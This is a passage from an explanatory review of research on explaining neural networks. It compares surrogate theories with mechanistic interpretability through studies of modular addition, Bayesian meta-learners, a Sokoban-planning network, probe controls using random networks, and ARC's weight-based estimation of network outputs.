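For a modulus of n = 59, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving a gap of more than 0.4 between the right answer's score of 4 and any other answer's score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving a gap of more than 0.8. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number found in trained networks grew in much the same way.

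McCracken and colleagues also propose that the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem splits a sum into smaller ones. On the 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is in both groups.

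A prime modulus can't be split this way, but waves can do something similar. Each neuron is active for a group of answers near the peak of its wave. Neurons of different frequencies respond to different groups containing the right answer, and only the right answer gets strong support from all of them. To test this, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In later layers of transformers, the fit needed waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b. When the modulus was 66, the networks more often learned frequencies that divide it exactly, as the proposal suggests.

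This proposal describes more networks than the Clock or the Pizza does, but it predicts less about each one. It doesn't specify how a network computes its waves, so the Clock and the Pizza could both be ways of carrying it out.

Some of the same researchers later examined two networks that Zhong's group had released, one a supposed Clock and the other a supposed Pizza (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They grouped the neurons in the layer after attention by frequency and looked at the inputs to each group. If the network had already added the angles, those inputs should form a ring, with one point for each sum. In both networks they instead formed a filled disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

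A theorem in the same paper explains the disc. If each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and the two waves have the same phase, the inputs to the neurons must form a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The torus appeared in networks that receive the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their inspection provides strong evidence against the Clock as a description of the layer they examined, correcting an earlier account that was also based on inspection. Still, the two transformers had scored very differently on Zhong's tests, so having the same shape in one layer doesn't make their whole computations identical.

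### How training selects the frequencies

The margin theorem describes where training ends but not the path it takes. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) derived that path for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron turns towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error, in effect maximising its own utility function. The first neuron to grow large becomes active, and the loss drops. The active neurons then jointly minimise the loss, and the process repeats with the error that remains.

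For modular addition with the squared activation, the utility is highest when all of a neuron's weights are waves of the strongest frequency the network hasn't yet learned, so the network should learn frequencies in order of their strength in the input code. For dormant neurons of a given size, the minimum wait for a frequency is proportional to 1/strength³, so it is eight times as long for a frequency half as strong. Kunin and colleagues tested this with a modulus of 20 and a code made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, and a numerical version of the theory closely matched the actual training.

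In the usual one-hot encoding, a single 1 in a list of zeros, every frequency is equally strong, so strength can't determine which one a neuron learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice to the random starting weights. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that starts with the largest amplitude and the best-aligned phases increases its advantage until it dominates.

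Their main experiments used ReLU networks with 512 neurons, a modulus of 23 and a standard optimiser, without the L2,3 penalty, which He and colleagues call non-standard. Each neuron still ended with one frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared. This shows that the margin theorem's predictions hold outside its assumptions, but it also provides another explanation for them. If each neuron is equally likely to end with any of the frequencies, each frequency will appear in about 47 of the 512 neurons, and the chance that any is missing is negligible. Finding every frequency in a wide network therefore doesn't show that the margin is responsible.

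He and colleagues also explain how the neurons combine. A single neuron's output is noisy because it contains other waves besides the one that peaks at the right answer. But neurons with the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves cancel when the network adds the neurons' outputs. This account explains what each neuron contributes, whereas a theory of the margin can show that the arrangement is optimal.

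### Matching a network's memory to a statistician's

For networks that learn in context, the surrogate is an ideal Bayesian learner. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared the internal workings of this learner with those of LSTMs, an older network design with a fixed-size internal state. Ten of their tasks were prediction tasks, such as predicting flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying both against using the better one.

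The trained networks' predictions were nearly indistinguishable from those of the ideal agents. In the bandit tasks, where several strategies can be equally good, the networks earned about the same reward as the ideal agents. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the ideal behaviour. In two illustrated tasks, the networks kept matching the ideal agents for 30 steps, although they had been trained on only 20.

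The internal state of an ideal agent for coin flips is the number of heads and tails so far. Mikulik and colleagues tested whether the network's state corresponds to this count, using the computer science concept of simulation. Machine A simulates machine B if B's states can be translated into A's so that the translation remains correct after every new input and always leads to the same output. For continuous states the translation can only be approximate, so they trained a small separate network to do it. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs changed.

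When Mikulik and colleagues translated the network's states into the ideal agent's, the ideal agent gave almost the same outputs from them as the network did. The reverse translation worked less well. When they built a network state from the ideal agent's state alone, the network's output from it was sometimes clearly different.

They suspect that the networks store more information than the task requires. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the ideal agent in the same state, because both contain two heads and one tail. An LSTM may end in a different state for each order, and no translation can map the agent's single state to both. Training rewards good predictions but does not directly reward discarding the order.

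A successful translation shows that the network's state contains the information in the counts, but doesn't by itself show that training put it there. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often matched about as well as those of trained ones. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, and a flexible translator can work out the counts from that state. In the prediction tasks, untrained networks did not resemble the ideal agent, so the match after training is more informative.

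Even a perfect translation in both directions would not identify the algorithm. The test could not distinguish the two procedures from the coin example, a tally of heads and a running forecast, because for a given number of flips each tally corresponds to exactly one forecast. Inspection thus supported the Bayesian surrogate's description of what the network must remember, but also indicated that the network may remember more. It did not show how the network does the calculation.

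### Signs of planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play by reinforcement learning, without building in a planning procedure or a model of the rules. They argued from its behaviour that it plans. For example, it learned from relatively little data, and its success rate rose by 4.7% when it could process the starting position for six extra steps before moving.

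The idea that the network acts as if it planned is a loose surrogate, because extra time could help for reasons other than planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) made the idea testable. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network represents its plan causally if a simple model can predict the plan from the network's internal state, and if changing that state changes the network's actions to match.

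They trained the same kind of network, with 1.29 million weights, on levels of 10 × 10 squares with four boxes. They then used a linear probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probe had an F1 score of 86% on hard levels and correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

To test causality, the researchers changed the internal state so that the probe's output pointed in a different direction. The network followed the new direction 49% of the time. Many failures involved moves that would have trapped a box. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and required only one to work.

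A probe for the player's own moves had an F1 score of 72%, but changing its output altered the player's move only 7% of the time, or 21% with three attempts.

The plan also explains why the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. The surrogate led to a new prediction that circling gives the network time to plan. If so, the plan should be worse than usual when a circle starts and then improve faster than usual. Inspection helped confirm this. The plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at similar times in other games, and then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60. Giving the network six extra steps at the start of the game removed about 75% of the early circles.

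A network can plan without searching, which Taufeeque and colleagues define as generating several plans, estimating how well each would turn out, and choosing the best. They found no internal estimate of a plan's value, and the thinking time the network needed for a level did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

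### How the network extends its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that the network stores its plans in a form that can be read without a probe. Its internal state consists of 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. If a box has to go two squares down and then two to the right, a "down" channel is active on its first two squares and a "right" channel on the next two.

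Changing the channels for box moves redirected the network in 86% of cases, slightly more than with the earlier probe. For the player's moves, the rate rose from 21% to 53%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Repeatedly erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with only 10% for the other 37.

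The network's weights show how these plans form:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Small filters extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some filters continue straight on, and weaker ones turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same filters carry these back along a path and erase the part that leads to a dead end.
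4. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. The network initially had both routes active, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

This is much closer to search than the earlier study had suggested, since the network builds competing routes and selects between them. But the strength of a route is not an estimate of its reward. The network loses points for each step in training, so an agent that maximises reward should give longer routes a lower value, but the channels don't represent them that way. The network usually takes short routes because they connect a box to its target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. Taufeeque and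 colleagues used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes, which someone who knew only the as-if objective would not have expected.

Researchers can also use the mechanism to extend the network's abilities. The earlier study adapted the network to larger boards and found that it failed on zigzag corridors of 16 × 16 squares or more, however much time it had to compute. A surrogate that was a perfectly reliable planner would have solved them. In the later study, multiplying the path-extending filters by 1.4 made long paths more stable and let the network solve a level of 40 × 40 squares.

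Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a system that has learned to pursue a goal by reasoning internally. Whether it qualifies depends on how closely a path's strength must resemble an estimate of value. The evidence for the planning mechanism is stronger. It comes from predictions, interventions and direct examination of the weights, and the main components also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts. The account is incomplete because 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

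## What surrogate and mechanistic explanations can each establish

In the Sokoban studies, treating the network as a planner was enough to predict why it walks in circles, but finding which filters to strengthen so that it could solve a larger level required inspecting the network's internals.

### Prediction, intervention and cost

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose three signs that researchers understand training: they can predict a model's properties before training ends, redirect a training run that is going wrong, and design training to produce the properties they want. Derived surrogates do well at prediction, because theorists can write down the coin statistician's forecasts, or the order in which simplified word2vec picks up its patterns, before anyone trains a network. Biderman and colleagues consider most mechanistic interpretability descriptive, because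 it covers what a finished model computes, not why training led to it. They add that prediction alone is not understanding, since researchers can fit a curve to past training runs without knowing what drives it.

A derived surrogate can predict the effect of changing a network's training data, such as adding a faint W to a denoiser's training images, but not the effect of removing part of the network.

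Neither kind of explanation is guaranteed to hold for new inputs. Simplified copies can fail on them, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which circuits also failed to generalise. Inspecting the network can at least reveal reasons for doubt, such as the coin network's learned position codes.

Surrogates usually take less work and can be used at any scale, because fitting one requires only a model's outputs. Researchers can therefore study commercial models whose weights are secret. Mechanistic work requires the weights and much more labour. Two detailed studies have only partly explained even the small Sokoban network. Researchers may also have to repeat the work for the next network, although Biderman and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and colleagues that found the same high-level mechanisms in models of different sizes and at different stages of training.

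### Why looking inside does not settle the matter

The main argument against relying on behaviour alone is that many explanations fit the same outputs. Different reward functions can produce identical behaviour, and someone predicting coin flips makes the same forecasts whether they keep a tally of heads or a running average. Cognitive scientists faced the same problem when studying people, which is one reason they took up brain imaging. Interpretability researchers have likewise moved from studying outputs to studying internal activity.

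*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem underspecification. It also affects methods that only predict something from a network's internal data, such as linear probes, because many predictors can fit the same data. Methods that intervene on a network have a different problem, overdetermination, which arises when several pathways could each produce the behaviour alone.

The paper gives a minimal example in which a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher looking for the responsible circuit sets B to 0, the output still equals X. Setting A to 0 instead gives the same result. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because A and B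 are interchangeable.

More interventions help in this case. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, and overdetermination by intervening in more ways. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways. Backup pathways may become active only in some contexts, and networks sometimes compensate when a researcher disables an important part.

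### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how serious the problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first ran every circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

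They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. To test whether some neurons carry out a step of an algorithm, a researcher replaces their values with those from a run on a different input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

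For example, given the inputs 0 and 1, the first algorithm outputs 1 because at least one input is 1 and they are not both 1. If the researcher replaces the values of the neurons for "at least one is 1" with their values from a run on 0 and 0, the output should change to 0. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps whose results the algorithm predicts correctly. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match the two algorithms to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

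These totals overstate the number of different explanations, because a circuit with one added neuron, or the same algorithm found in different neurons, counts as a new one. More importantly, two different algorithms passed the same causal test in the same network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

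These networks may be too simple to represent real ones, which have to use their neurons for many tasks at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates together, the number of explanations fell, although the decline was no longer clear beyond four gates. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

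Flexible mappings between an algorithm and a network make it even easier to find a match. As with the untrained networks in the bandit tasks, an unrestricted mapping can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the network's internal state and assigns the value the algorithm would have at that point. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this kind can in general produce explanations even for random networks. Allowing only linear mappings prevents the lookup, but the result then depends on the assumption that networks store concepts linearly.

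### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 places and the usual 5% threshold, about 500 would pass by chance.

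The paper named after this fish uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain none. In neural network research, that system is usually a network with random weights. Researchers have obtained plausible-looking results from such networks using maps of the pixels that influence a classifier, searches for circuits, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal vectors into many rarely active features.

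The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability study can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on chance, such as the random seed or the choice of data, or the researchers omit a statistical correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
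- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another. For example, they show that a probe can read a concept from a network and conclude that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, which was the salmon's problem. For much of the mismatch problem, the paper recommends applying the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights. If r of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

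p = (1 + r)/(B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them scores as well and 0.08 if seven do.

The paper applied this test to BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, using linear probes that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. Probes can work on a random copy because even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

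In another test, researchers used probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places from the way Pythia-160m, a small open language model, represents their names. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone reached an R² of about 0.45, and probes on the output of the random layers still reached about 0.38. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random ones, so the trained layers do add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

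Random copies are a useful control for surrogates too. Deutch and colleagues used untrained models to test the claim that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning. But the control can't solve non-identifiability. In the XOR network, both algorithms could outperform a random baseline, and the researcher would still not know which one to report.

### Whether a network has one true explanation

Some researchers hold that each network has a correct explanation, whether or not current methods can find it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which consists of the computations it performs on what it has learned to represent. They define a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the network itself rather than the software around it, refers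 to things that really exist in the network, traces an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and is falsifiable.

An as-if objective does not meet this definition. It is closer to what they call a telic explanation, which accounts for something by its purpose, as when we say that the heart is for pumping blood. The definition also requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's own values closely at each layer, so producing the right outputs is not enough.

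Under a strict definition, internal activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and a researcher can make the network mistake one input for another by changing that activity. A successful probe shows only that the first condition is met.

The XOR results are the most serious objection to this position, because they show several algorithms passing a strict causal test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the explanation inside a network is nevertheless unique, and their layer-by-layer standard rules out some rivals. In the network with two copies of X, for example, it rules out the circuit with only A, because that circuit sets B to 0, while the real B is 1 whenever X is 1. The standard works less well when the explanation is written in terms of concepts instead of neurons, because comparing the explanation with the network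 then requires a mapping between them, and a flexible mapping can make almost any explanation match.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the person asking, who has to decide how much precision is enough. Their view also relies on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. If the conjecture is false, a network could have a true explanation that is of no use to anyone.

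Pragmatists judge an explanation by what it helps people do. Páez argued for a pragmatic approach in 2019, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts one, treating every explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of questions. On this view, having several explanations is less of a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

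Researchers could choose questions that make their favourite explanation do best. According to the paper, its framework can't prevent this, but researchers should declare their choices so that readers can judge them. Once the questions, the allowed explanations and the error measure are fixed, which explanation does best is a matter of fact.

That reply deals with bias, but it doesn't help someone who worries about questions nobody thought to ask. Two explanations that are equally useful today can give different predictions for future inputs, and someone deciding whether to trust a network may care most about those inputs. This is the best reason for wanting the true mechanism. However, as the paper argues, a realist still needs evidence that singles out one explanation, so both sides have the same practical problem.

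### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, that predicts how networks train. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics would start from the training rule and predict averages and other coarse quantities. Among other things, they want the theory to be simple and useful, with explicit limits on where it applies.

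One such quantity is sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight w as ½·s·w², where s is the sharpness. A gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηs, so if s is above 2/η, the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20, and at a sharpness of 25 each step would multiply w by −1.5. In experiments on real networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near it. Researchers can explain why it stays there, but they don't yet have a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

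This rule predicts a number for many different networks but gives no information about what any of them has learned. Critics say that such theories are too low-level to explain the behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues partly agree. They expect questions about meaning to remain the work of mechanistic interpretability, because nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs in a photograph. Learning mechanics could test assumptions that interpretability researchers often make, such as that concepts correspond to directions or that each concept is active on only a few inputs. It could also explain how the mechanisms form.

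Another objection is that decades of work have not produced such a theory, and that the networks theorists can solve are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues reply that other sciences also took decades, and that partial theories are already useful. For example, theory shows how to scale a network's settings so that the best step size hardly changes as the network gets wider. Engineers can then find a good step size on a small model and use it for a large one.

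This success concerns how to train a network, not what the network will do. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar gap. Engineers routinely predict a language model's final loss from its size and computing budget, but have had much less success predicting its abilities, biases or safety.

### Estimates computed from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to predict a network's behaviour from its weights without requiring anyone to understand them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the target of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation.

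Mechanistic estimates avoid relying on samples because samples support a conclusion about other inputs only if they are representative. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling suggests that it nearly always outputs 1. A purely mechanistic estimate would include those hundred results but would not extend them to other inputs without a reason based on the network's structure. A fidelity test of a surrogate also depends on its samples being representative.

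Knowing the structure can also make rare events much easier to estimate. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million would be enough to estimate the three failure probabilities separately.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reached the target for one kind of network. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain feed-forward networks, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The expected output of a single neuron is easy to calculate. If its weights are 3 and 4 and its inputs are independent standard normal variables, their weighted sum is normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. After ReLU, the neuron's average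 output is 5/√(2π), or 1.99. Estimating this from 10,000 samples would typically give an error of about 0.03.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. The algorithm tracks averages, variances, correlations and, if necessary, higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. It uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes these statistics. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related inputs, so the departures are small and the algorithm can ignore most of them. If n is the width and K the highest order it tracks, the average squared error shrinks as 1/n^K.

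For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The algorithm also estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would almost always have missed such rare events. But the advantage shrinks with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling despite doing less arithmetic, because the team did not optimise them for the hardware.

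The most serious objection is that these networks are untrained. Training can make a few higher-order statistics important, and the algorithm would miss them because it tracks only the lowest orders. ARC replies that the result is like the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the next step is to update the explanation each time training changes them. ARC hopes to do this with no more computation than the training itself. There is little evidence so far that this plan will work. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, the network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

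ARC expects that the result may be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand, so one might also doubt that it would be an explanation at all. This matters less for ARC's purpose, which is to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic output. To prevent a trivial solution, in which the explanation simply states the right average, ARC requires accurate estimates across many randomly chosen contexts. Similarly, further interventions ruled out the incomplete circuits in the network with two copies of X.

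ARC has since opened a contest to improve its methods for random networks. Entrants can use any algorithm, including ones that rely on sampling.
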